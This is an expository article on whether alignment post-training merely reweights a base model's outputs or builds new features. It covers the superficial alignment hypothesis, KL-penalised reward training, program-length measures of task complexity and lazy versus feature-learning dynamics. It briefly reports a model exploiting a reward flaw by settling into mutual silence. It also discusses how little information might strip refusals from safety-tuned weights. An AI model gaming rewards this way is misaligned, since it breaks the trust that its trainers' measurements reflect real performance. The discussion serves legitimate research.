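# Is alignment fine-tuning shallow reweighting or genuine feature learning?

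## What does it mean to call alignment training superficial?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one. To write a reply, a program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

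Developers build these models in two stages. During pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token across a large amount of text. The resulting base model continues text in whatever way the preceding text suggests. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since the training text includes both kinds of document. Post-training, which covers all later training, produces a model that follows instructions, responds as an assistant and declines some requests. Researchers often call this stage "alignment", even when it has little to do with values.

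Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce good answers to a set of prompts. Preference training then uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues describe it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), people compare pairs of answers from the SFT model, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer higher. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. The paper's method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one relative to a frozen reference copy of the model. A variant for mathematics and code, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses a program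 to check each answer and rewards the correct ones.

Safety tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers can do this without a separate training method by adding harmful prompts and suitable refusals to the SFT examples and preference pairs.

### The hypothesis and its rival

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis and gave it its usual wording. It proposes that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can write like a forum, an encyclopedia or a novel. On this view, alignment selects the style of a helpful assistant and leaves the rest unchanged. The paper infers that a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment, and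 supports this with a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples.

The opposing view is that post-training builds something the base model lacked. The strong form of this view says it builds new features, meaning properties of the input that the network computes internally and that later layers can use, while a weaker form says it builds new abilities. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that style settles after about 100 examples while reasoning keeps improving, and they called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Their evidence bears on the corollary more than on features, because a rising test score could come from new internal features or from more dependable use of old ones.

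### The formal case for reweighting

The best argument for the hypothesis comes from the mathematics of preference training. The reinforcement-learning step in RLHF does not chase reward freely. It looks for the distribution over replies, p, that maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_base)

Here r(y) is the reward for a reply y, and E is the average over replies drawn from p. The KL divergence measures how far p has moved from the starting distribution, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. In practice the starting distribution is usually the SFT model's, but the argument is the same for the base model's. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, and the model loses its fluency and variety.

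The optimum has a closed form:

p*(y) = p_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. With p* defined this way, the objective equals β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*). The first term does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best choice is p = p*. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the pre-trained model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Each reply keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward.

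That factor can be very large. Suppose a base model refuses a certain harmful request 1% of the time, every refusal earns a reward exactly 1 higher than every non-refusal, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the initial odds of a refusal, 1 to 99, by exp(1/0.1), or about 22,026. The new odds are roughly 222 to 1, a probability just over 99.5%. The result depends heavily on β, since the probability would reach only 2.7% at β = 1, about 7% at 0.5, and about 60% at 0.2. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write the same relation in logarithms and point out that reward training can therefore produce changes in behaviour that look sudden even though nothing new has appeared.

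Two details of the example matter for safety. First, replies other than refusals keep their proportions to one another, so harmful answers become rare but are otherwise unchanged. Second, the near-total change in behaviour requires only about 4.6 nats of KL divergence, close to the logarithm of 100 (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). A small divergence can therefore accompany a large change in behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes an experiment in which a model playing a teacher was limited to 10 or 20 nats for a whole episode. The model used some of this allowance early to settle into a pattern of mutual silence, which exploited a flaw in the reward and added little further divergence.

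The same formula also describes SFT. Li and Liu solve for the reward that would make the formula return the distribution of the example answers. That reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability among the examples and its probability under the base model. In theory, then, imitation and reward training both reweight the base model and differ only in where the weights come from.

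### Why the formula cannot settle the question

The trouble is that the last step works for anything. Take any fine-tuned model and define the reward as

r(y) = β · log( p_tuned(y) / p_base(y) )

Substituting this into the formula gives back exactly the tuned model, with Z equal to 1. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, state that any language model is therefore the solution to a KL-penalised reward problem around the pre-trained one. This requires only that the base model give some probability to everything the tuned model can write, which a softmax over finite logits always does. Even a model fine-tuned on a language absent from its pre-training text is a reweighting of its base, as is an unrelated model with the same vocabulary. Calling a model a reweighting of its base thus doesn't distinguish shallow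 training from deep training, because r can hold any amount of new knowledge.

The formula gives the optimum rather than describing a training run, and Korbak and colleagues note that a network with a fixed set of weights may not be able to represent that optimum. The penalty may also matter less than the theory suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which an explicit penalty changed little compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence.

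One repair is to require more than a nonzero probability. A reply of a hundred tokens, each with probability one in ten, has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so no one will ever see the base model write it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, also distinguishes token probabilities, which are usually nonzero, from sequence probabilities, which can be extremely small. Li and Liu instead propose "accessible support", the set of behaviours a model can produce in practice within a finite budget of sampling and search. They call training elicitation if it makes accessible behaviours more likely and creation if it makes new behaviours accessible. They concede that accessible support has no unique estimator, since it depends on the budget.

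We can test whether training only reweights what a model can already do by giving the model a fixed number of attempts at each question before and after training. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) did this for RLVR, allowing up to thousands of attempts per question. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised the share of correct first attempts from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts per question both versions solved every question. Across all benchmarks, one 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 48 questions that its starting model had not solved within the limit, and failed to solve 175 that the starting model had. These results mostly fit the claim that RLVR only reweights existing abilities, but the 48 newly solved questions contradict it. The starting model had already learned from a larger reasoning model's answers, so the results apply only to the RLVR step.

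Token-level evidence points the same way. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined the positions where RLVR had shifted a model's next-token probabilities most. Under one training algorithm, only about 5% of the tuned model's top choices at those positions had a probability below 1% before training. But a text can be very improbable even if each of its tokens is plausible. For example, a sequence of twenty choices that each had a 5% chance has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶.

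The other fix is to restrict r. "Alignment reweights the base model" becomes a substantive claim if r must be simple, or if a small computation must be able to produce r from features the base model already has. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) impose a strict version of this restriction in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They freeze every layer of the base model except the last, which turns the final internal state into logits, and train that layer to imitate the aligned model. The change in each token's logit is then a linear function of features the base model already computes.

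For LLaMA-2 7B, a new output layer was enough for safety. The share of harmful answers to plainly harmful questions fell from 66% to zero, matching the official chat model. On grade-school mathematics, the new layer raised accuracy only from 3.7% to 14.0%, against 23.0% for the chat model. So the base model's last-layer features already separated requests to refuse from requests to answer, at least on that test, while arithmetic needed changes in earlier layers. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) object that "superficial" need not mean "linear in the last layer". The objection is fair, but it weakens only the inference from the mathematics result, since a short rule might act in earlier layers.

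A reward that carries over between models of different sizes would also count as simple, because it could not depend on the fine details of either model. Mitchell and colleagues used the difference in log-probabilities between a small chat model and its base as the reward, and added it to the log-probabilities of a large base model. For Llama-2, the small models had 7 billion parameters and the large one had 70 billion. Averaged over three model families, the combination recovered nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy from the small tuned model to the large tuned one. Helpfulness improved more when they scaled up the fine-tuned part, so the small models' reward lacked some of what post-training taught the large models.

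In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Yifan Zhou (2026) cut base models and their tuned descendants at the same depth and joined the early layers of one to the late layers of the other. The late layers of OpenMath2, a mathematics-tuned descendant of Llama-3.1-8B, moved the choice between its preferred token and the base model's by 3.43 logits when given the base model's early-layer state, and by 3.28 when given OpenMath2's own. That large change needed nothing new from the earlier layers. By contrast, across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned late layers added 0.76 logits when given the base model's early-layer state and 2.44 when given their own.

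In a controlled test, Yifan Zhou taught two copies of a model to give identical answers, but requested the output format in plain words for one copy and with a meaningless code for the other. The late layers of the copy trained with the code depended more on that copy's own early layers, by 5.56 logits in one model and 4.18 in another. So we can't tell from a model's learned answers alone how it computes them.

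### Five senses of "shallow"

Much of the disagreement comes from one word doing several jobs. Researchers who call post-training shallow may have any of these claims in mind:

| Sense | The claim | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Little added information | Given the base model, a short description is enough to reach the tuned performance | Length in bits of the shortest known program that does it |
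| Few or low-rank weight changes | Training alters few weights, or moves each weight matrix along only a few directions | Number of changed weights; rank of the difference between matrices |
| Lazy dynamics | Throughout training the model behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights | Gap between the real model and the approximation |
| Unchanged internal features | The network computes the same properties of the input as before | Similarity of activations, layer by layer; features found in only one model |
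| Changes confined to the first output tokens | Tuned and base models differ mainly in how a reply opens | KL divergence at each position in the reply |

None of these implies another without further argument, so each needs its own evidence. Most of that evidence comes from open models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, because the measurements require the weights of both the tuned model and its base model.

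The amount of information that fine-tuning adds can differ sharply from the amount it changes the weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure added information by the length of a program that can use the base model's weights without counting them toward its length. Some of their programs contain a compressed set of training examples and a script that fine-tunes the model on them, so a modest number of bits can alter every weight. Others store a low-rank update directly, and these were the longest of the efficient programs they found. A low-rank update can therefore take more bits to store than the data that would produce a larger change.

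A low-rank update can still change a model's features. A rank-one update makes a layer respond to one direction in its input by writing along one direction in its output, and a large update early in the network changes the signal that every later layer receives. Lazy training, in which the weights move so little that the model stays approximately linear in them, can still change every weight matrix in all directions at once. It can also memorise a long list of arbitrary answers, because a model that is linear in billions of weights has enough capacity to store them. Theory for very wide networks ties lazy dynamics to nearly fixed features, but whether this holds for a fine-tuned transformer of ordinary width has to be measured.

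It is hard to establish that fine-tuning left a model's features unchanged. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and SFT models with a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the score stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the end, which seems to show that SFT changed little before the last few layers. But in Yifan Zhou's experiments, which include a smaller model from the same family, tuned late layers had about three times as large an effect when they received the tuned model's early state as when they received the base model's. The comparison is loose, since some of Zhou's models had also gone through preference training, but it suggests that early differences too small to affect a global score can matter a good deal to later layers.

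The crosscoder is a finer instrument that learns one dictionary of features for both models and gives each feature a separate output vector for each model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes the usual test, which compares the lengths of the two vectors. Roughly equal lengths mean the models share the feature, and a vector near zero in one model means the feature belongs to the other.

Alignment training can change the start of a reply without changing the model's features, and in one case it did. Chen and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 and its chat version differed most in roughly the first ten tokens, and their new output layer closed the gap there almost completely. But a change at the start can also depend on new features. A model that opens with a refusal has to classify the whole request before it writes the first word, and it may do so with a feature that safety tuning built. Unchanged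 features also don't limit changes to the start, because an output layer trained on frozen features can alter the choice of token anywhere in the reply.

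## How much information does post-training add to a model?

The earliest evidence came from LIMA, a model that Zhou and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens, to test the superficial alignment hypothesis. They drew 600 examples from Stack Exchange and wikiHow, mostly by automatic sampling and filtering, and chose 150 by hand from a Reddit writing forum. They wrote another 200 themselves in the even tone of a helpful assistant and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with answers from the leading systems of April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

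In a side experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, training on up to 16 times as many forum examples did not improve the quality ratings, but using more varied prompts and better-filtered answers did. Adding 30 sample dialogues to LIMA's training set raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to converse during pre-training and needed only a little more training to bring out that ability.

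*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested a method called URIAL, which uses a prompt instead of fine-tuning. The same 1,011-token prompt precedes every question, describing the assistant's role and giving three sample questions with carefully styled answers. OpenAI models rated replies to 1,000 instructions on a scale of 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. With the prompt, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its official instruction-tuned version. The base Llama-2 70B with the prompt also scored slightly higher than its chat version (4.74 to 4.67), but the weaker Llama-2 7B scored lower than its chat version (4.33 to 4.47).

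In the same paper, Lin and colleagues had an aligned model write an answer, always taking its most probable token, and checked how highly its base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. For Llama-2 7B and its chat version, the base model ranked the token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. In three pairs of base and aligned models, only 5–7% of tokens ranked lower than third. Many of these were related to style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".

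This comparison helps the base model a lot, because at every position the base model reads the aligned model's answer up to that point. The comparison also counts all tokens equally. In an example from Chen and colleagues, LLaMA-2's chat version adds the costs of three kinds of pastry, $204, $160 and $330, and gets $694. The base model with a retrained output layer sets out the same steps but gets $894. The totals differ by one digit, so a count of shifted tokens would barely reflect the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. Lin and colleagues accept that mathematics, coding and agent tasks may still need tuning.

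Preference scores can also fail to reflect whether answers are correct. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of grade-school test problems, and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the same answers using the comparison prompt from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24% of the time. LIMA and URIAL therefore give good evidence that a model can adopt an assistant's manner from few examples, but much weaker evidence about getting answers right.

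### Task complexity

Examples, prompts and weight updates are hard to compare because they come in different units. Vergara-Browne and colleagues convert them all to bits. They define a task as a distribution over inputs together with a rule that scores outputs, and a program's score on the task is its average over that distribution. The complexity of task T at score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score:

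C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The conditional version lets the program read a model's weights, θ, without counting them towards its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

The information a model contains about a task is the difference in length between the shortest program that reaches a given score without the model and the shortest one that reaches it with the model. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that, for many useful tasks, scoring well requires a long program without the model but only a short one with it.

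Nobody can compute either quantity in general. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one, and no general procedure can tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Experiments can give only upper bounds, because the complexity is at most the length of any program that reaches the score. Finding a short program is therefore firm support for the hypothesis, while failing to find one is weak evidence against it, because a shorter one may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also do not measure the complexity without a model. They assume, plausibly, that solving word problems from scratch takes a very long program.

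In the experiments, a program is a Python script plus any file it needs. Standard libraries are free. The researchers build programs in three ways:

- **From data.** The file holds compressed training examples, and the script unpacks them and fine-tunes the model on them. The compression method, arithmetic coding, spends about −log₂ p bits on a token to which the model gives probability p. A token with probability one half costs one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 costs ten, so text that the model already predicts well takes up little room.
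- **From adapters.** The file holds the weights of a trained LoRA update, at 16 bits per number. A variant learns how much precision each matrix needs and can use fewer.
- **From prompts.** The file holds a compressed prompt, which the script unpacks and places before each question, much as URIAL does.

The researchers varied settings such as the number of examples and kept only the programs that no other program matched or beat on both length and score. Most of the shortest remaining programs came from prompts, the mid-length ones from training data, and the longest from adapters.

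### What the measurements found

The base models were SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two versions of Olmo3 (7 billion and 32 billion). Without adaptation, they solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the grade-school mathematics problems. The translation scores below are in BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

| Base model and task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B, mathematics | 4,358 bits | 72.2% |
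| Olmo3-32B, mathematics | about 1.2 × 10⁶ bits | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B, English to French | 3,992 bits | 34.43, up from 22.63 |
| Olmo3-7B, mathematics, best score found | 5 × 10⁶ bits | 67.6% |
| Olmo3-7B, instruction following, best score found | 2.5 × 10⁷ bits | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3, mathematics, best score found | about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits | 58.4% |

The script accounts for much of the length of the shortest programs, taking 3,704 bits for the prompt methods and 2,832 for training on a subset of the data. That leaves at most about 1,500 of the 4,358 bits to describe the mathematics task, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. A model cannot learn arithmetic from so little, so Olmo3-32B must already have been able to solve most of these problems.

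The SmolLM3 plateau at 5 × 10¹⁰ bits reflects the search for programs more than how much the model had to learn. Storing three billion weights at 16 bits each takes about that many bits, so the best program found was in effect a complete copy of the fine-tuned model. In principle, a program could produce the same model by storing the training data and repeating the training run exactly. The whole mathematics training set compresses to about 3 × 10⁷ bits, so this program would be less than a thousandth of the length.

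Vergara-Browne and colleagues then ran the same search on post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B. For these models, lengthening the program beyond 10⁴ bits (a little over a kilobyte) hardly changed the score. They conclude that pre-training makes a high score reachable, though often only with a long program, and that post-training makes it reachable with a very short one.

There are two reasons to be careful with that conclusion. The developers of both models had included the training data for the mathematics and instruction-following tasks in post-training, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues say could explain part of the effect. A model already trained on a task's data needs little further information to do well on it. The base checkpoints also come from the end of the first training stage, before a middle stage that preceded post-training. For SmolLM3, this middle stage covered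 3.2 trillion tokens, compared with 37.5 billion unique tokens in post-training, so it may account for some of the effect attributed to post-training.

The later stages also raised SmolLM3's best mathematics score from 58.4% to 82.8%, and no program in the study brought the base model to that level. A program containing the post-trained weights would do so, but it would be as long as the model itself. The measurements therefore don't establish that a short program could have produced the last 24 points.

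### Objections from larger training sets

Raghavendra and colleagues object that performance keeps rising as fine-tuning data grows. They fitted the accuracy P after training on D examples with a power law:

P = a · D^(1/b)

For Llama-3 8B on mathematics, a was 19.47 and b was 7.66. The fitted curve gives about 36% accuracy at 100 examples and 62% at 7,500, and each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by about 1.09. For coding, b was 23.43, so each doubling multiplies the score by only about 1.03. The law must eventually fail because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but over this range mathematics shows no sign of the plateau that LIMA found for chat. Larger models, including Llama-3 70B, improved in the same way.

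The same study tested whether fine-tuning can add facts by training Llama-3 8B on questions about 100 news events from after its training cutoff. The model's accuracy on direct questions rose from 8% to 65%. On questions that needed a further step of reasoning, such as naming the father of an artist in the news, it rose only from 12% to 37%. A copy that had first been trained on multi-step reasoning reached 81% on the direct questions and 55% on the others.

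Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that post-training for reasoning helps a model absorb new knowledge. But learning the new facts raised the reasoning copy's score by 49 points on the easier questions, from 32%, and by 28 points on the harder ones, from 27%, while the base model gained 57 and 25 points. The case that reasoning training helps a model use knowledge is stronger when the event appears in the prompt. With the event in the prompt, the reasoning copy answered 71% of the harder questions correctly, a gain of 44 points, while the base model answered 34%, a gain of 22. In either case, the result contradicts any claim that fine-tuning cannot add knowledge, though the words "almost entirely" in the original hypothesis allowed for some.

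Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their definition includes the target score for this reason. A task may need little information to reach a score of 70% and far more to reach 95%. The curves are also compatible with small amounts of information, because fine-tuning can't add more information than the dataset and the script contain. Even their full mathematics set, an expanded version of the one Raghavendra's team used, compresses to under 4 megabytes, compared with about 32 terabytes of pre-training text for SmolLM3.

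This is a good reply, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. The original version made a testable prediction that a rather small set of examples would be enough. The new version is stated in terms of "relatively small" programs and "relatively high" performance, and its proponents decline to set a threshold for either. Much of the dispute is therefore about which comparison to use. A few megabytes is tiny compared with pre-training, but mathematics needs a good deal more than the 1,000 examples of LIMA.

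An accuracy curve also can't show whether the extra examples brought out an existing ability or taught a new one, since both can start from the same score and both can improve with data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that may separate the two cases. Imagine a sender and a receiver with identical copies of a model. The receiver has the training questions, and the sender also has the answers. The sender encodes each answer using the current model, and both then train their copies on it before moving to the next. A surprising answer costs many bits and a predictable one costs few. The excess description length (EDL) is the total cost of the n answers, minus what the final model would need for n new examples:

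EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the model's loss on answer yᵢ to question xᵢ just before it trains on that example, and L_test is the final model's average loss on unseen examples. EDL measures only the learning that carries over to new questions. If the answers are random, a model may memorise all of them, but its loss on new random answers stays the same, so the expected EDL is zero.

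Donoway and colleagues use simplified cases to show how the measure should behave. When a skill has many separate parts, training has to cover them all before the model can do the task reliably. If there are 100 parts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to see every part. The information absorbed per example rises as coverage nears completion, then falls. When the model only has to learn which of its existing skills to use, it absorbs most of the information at the start. Learning format works the same way, and can produce an early burst that hides slower learning. That fits Raghavendra's data, in which style settled early and reasoning kept improving. These are toy models, however, and an accuracy curve alone isn't enough to determine which of them describes the mathematics results.

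### Objections from weight changes

Chen and colleagues base their objection on where in the network the new ability sits. Their retrained output layer was enough for LLaMA-2's refusals, but it recovered an average of 58% of the mathematics gain in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. It recovered 94% of the truthfulness gain in the smaller model and 67% in the larger. They conclude that alignment also includes deeper knowledge, which they link to reasoning and combining information across the context.

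Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the method on Olmo3-7B and got programs that were neither short nor accurate. The programs are long because the output layer is large. In LLaMA-2 7B, it has about 131 million weights, or 2.1 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. An update confined to the last layer can therefore take far more bits than a prompt that affects every layer. The reply shows that Chen's test is a poor measure of information, but it doesn't affect the finding about mathematics.

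*BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) also compresses the weight changes directly. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. In the main linear layers, it keeps only the sign of each weight's change and one number per matrix, initially the average size of that matrix's changes. It then adjusts these numbers so that the compressed model's logits match the fine-tuned model's on ordinary web text. If the changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, the initial one-bit version points in roughly the same direction as the true update, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8.

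Across 17 fine-tuned models of up to 70 billion parameters, compression reduced performance only slightly. For Llama-2 7B, the compressed chat model scored 44.95 on a truthfulness test, compared with 45.32 for the original chat model and 38.96 for the base model. On grade-school mathematics, it scored 20.2%, compared with 22.7% for the original and 13.6% for the base, so it lost about a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning. A rank-128 approximation of the same update did worse, scoring 17.8% at best.

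Liu and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that fine-tuning adds rather little information, but one bit per weight is a loose upper bound. For SmolLM3 it would come to 3 × 10⁹ bits, about a hundred times the size of the compressed mathematics data. BitDelta shows that the exact size of each weight's change matters little, in models whose training data only the developer has seen. It doesn't show that the change is minor, because the compressed update still moves every weight in the layers it covers.

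### Why a few bits can change a great deal

The number of bits needed to choose something doesn't depend on its size. Donoway and colleagues describe a learner with a list of possible rules, all equally likely at first, and an example that fits only one of them. If there are 1,024 rules, the example provides ten bits of information, whether each rule is a line long or fills a book. A base model asked for 2 + 2 might reply "4" or might reply that this is a simple addition problem. A single example can show which kind of answer to give, and the arithmetic comes from pre-training. This best explains how a program with so little room for task data could take Olmo3-32B to 72.2%.

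Task complexity also does not account for running time, so a short program is not always good evidence that the model already had an ability. Given enough computing power, a small script that makes a network play a board game against itself can turn random weights into a strong player, yet nobody would say that the random weights already contained the skill. Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker is similar, because a compact set of problems and a checking program can drive a very long training run (whether such runs make new problems solvable is a separate question). A short program is therefore stronger evidence of an existing ability when it uses little computation, as a prompt does, than when it trains the model for a long time.

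Both prompting and training on a small dataset can have large effects inside the model. A prompt changes no weights, but it alters the activations from which the model computes every later token. When a program trains the model on a small dataset, the program's length does not limit how far the features move. Donoway and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that their measure tracks predictive compression, not information at the level of internal representations.

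Vergara-Browne and colleagues originally planned to study features. They began with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into a dictionary of candidate features, and planned to track how the dictionary changed during adaptation. But two autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint produced very different features, so a difference between the base and tuned models could have come from the autoencoders themselves. They measured program length instead, which leaves the question about features unanswered.

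### What the tasks leave out about safety

Results on mathematics, translation and instruction following are weak evidence about refusal, and training a model to be a better assistant can make it less safe. In Chen and colleagues' tests, LIMA-style fine-tuning raised LLaMA-2 7B's share of harmful answers from 66% to 84%, apparently because the model learned to answer harmful questions helpfully too. The original LIMA training set included 13 examples in which the response declined or redirected a troubling request. The 65-billion-parameter model trained on it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues report that it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit.

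Reducing harmful answers to blunt requests seems to take little information. In the same tests by Chen and colleagues, URIAL's prompt cut LLaMA-2 7B's share of harmful answers from 66% to 7%. In another experiment, they compressed the difference between the base and chat models into a linear rule that uses only the base model's highest logits. Applying the rule from the 7-billion-parameter pair to the 13-billion-parameter base model cut harmful answers from 80% to zero. However, they trained the rule on questions from the same benchmark as the test, so this result may not carry over to other kinds of harmful requests.

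An average score is also a poor guide to safety. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs improves the average by only π · Δ. If one request in a thousand is harmful and a refusal rule saves five bits on each, the average improves by 0.005 bits per request, which would be easy to miss beside any change in style. Task complexity also averages over a fixed distribution of inputs, but people who want harmful answers may choose the rare inputs on which the rule fails.

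Removing refusals may also take a different amount of information than adding them. The amount needed for removal is the length of the shortest program that gets harmful answers out of the safety-tuned weights. If that program is short, the safeguard is easy to defeat. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest a related use of their framework, which is to decide whether to release a model's weights by measuring how much they shorten the best program for a dangerous task. If the weights shorten it very little, releasing them does not make the task easier. This test requires an estimate of the task's complexity without the model, which their experiments could not supply.

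## What separates lazy training from feature learning?

Measuring how much information training adds doesn't show what it does inside the network. The main theory of that process starts from the fact that a smooth function is close to a straight line over a short enough distance. Training is lazy if the network's weights stay within that distance of their starting values, and feature learning occurs when they move further.

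### The linear approximation and its kernel

Let θ stand for all the weights of a network, θ₀ for their values before training, and f(x; θ) for the output on an input x. For small changes in the weights,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) has one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The right-hand side is linear in the weights but usually not in the input, because each entry can depend on x nonlinearly. Training this linearised model is like fitting a linear regression whose input variables are the entries of the gradient. These variables are computed at the starting weights, so they stay fixed throughout training.

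A training step on one input also changes the output on others. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)

Suppose the right answer for x′ is y′, and training takes a small step of size η to reduce half the squared error on that example. The output on x then changes by about η · K(x, x′) · (y′ − f(x′)), so a correction on x′ has a large effect on x when the kernel value is large and no effect when it is zero. A language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary, so its kernel gives a matrix for each pair of inputs, but the same reasoning applies.

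Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced this kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). They proved that as the hidden layers of a randomly initialised network become infinitely wide, the kernel converges to a function that stays fixed throughout training. With squared error, the whole training run can then be solved exactly. The error splits into separate patterns that each shrink exponentially, and those with the largest kernel components shrink fastest.

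Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) point out in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that every run stays close to its linearised model at first. Training is lazy if it stays close until the end. In the feature-learning regime, the gradients change substantially while the loss falls, and the kernel changes with them.

### A model with two weights

The smallest model that shows both regimes is

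f(x) = a · b · x

Here a · x is a hidden feature and b is its output weight. The gradient with respect to a is b · x, and with respect to b it is a · x, so the kernel is (a² + b²) · x · x′. For x = x′ = 1, this is a² + b².

Suppose training has to raise the product ab by 1. If a and b both start at 10, each has to grow only to about 10.05, and the kernel goes from 200 to 202. The linear approximation is almost exact. Using it, we would increase each weight by 0.05, which gives a product of 101.0025 instead of 101.

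If the weights start at a = b = 0.1, the same rise takes the product from 0.01 to 1.01. Each weight grows about tenfold, and the kernel goes from 0.02 to 2.02. The linear approximation fails badly, since it would move each weight by 5, which would give a product of 26.01. So the same architecture can make the same change in output in either regime, depending on where the weights start.

Chizat and colleagues give a test for laziness under squared error that needs only the starting weights:

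κ = (distance to the target) × (curvature of the model) / (size of the gradient)²

Curvature here means how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. Training is lazy when κ is far below 1, though it can also be lazy when κ is large. In the toy model, the curvature and the distance to the target are both 1, so κ is 1/(a² + b²), which is 0.005 for the large weights and 50 for the small ones.

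### Why scale matters as well as width

Chizat and colleagues showed that the scale of the output can make almost any model train lazily, not just the very wide networks in Jacot and colleagues' proof. If we multiply the output by a constant while keeping the distance to the target bounded, κ falls by the same factor, because the weights can reach the target with a much smaller movement.

The toy model shows this when a = b = 0.1 and the output is multiplied by 10,000. The output starts at 100, and raising it to 101 increases the kernel by 1%, the same as with a = b = 10. κ is again 0.005, though the model still has only two weights.

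Large width can produce the same κ. Suppose a model adds up m products with random starting weights of typical size 1 and divides the sum by √m. For a target at distance 1, κ is about 1/(2√m). With 10,000 products, κ is about 0.005 and each weight moves by only about 0.005. If the model divides the sum by m instead, κ stays near 1/2 however many products it adds. An infinitely wide network can therefore still learn features if its output has the right scale.

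Chizat and colleagues also tested whether laziness could explain the success of deep learning. They trained image classifiers from random weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A widened VGG-11 network reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training but only 61.7% when a large output scale made its training lazy. A ResNet's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 56.7%.

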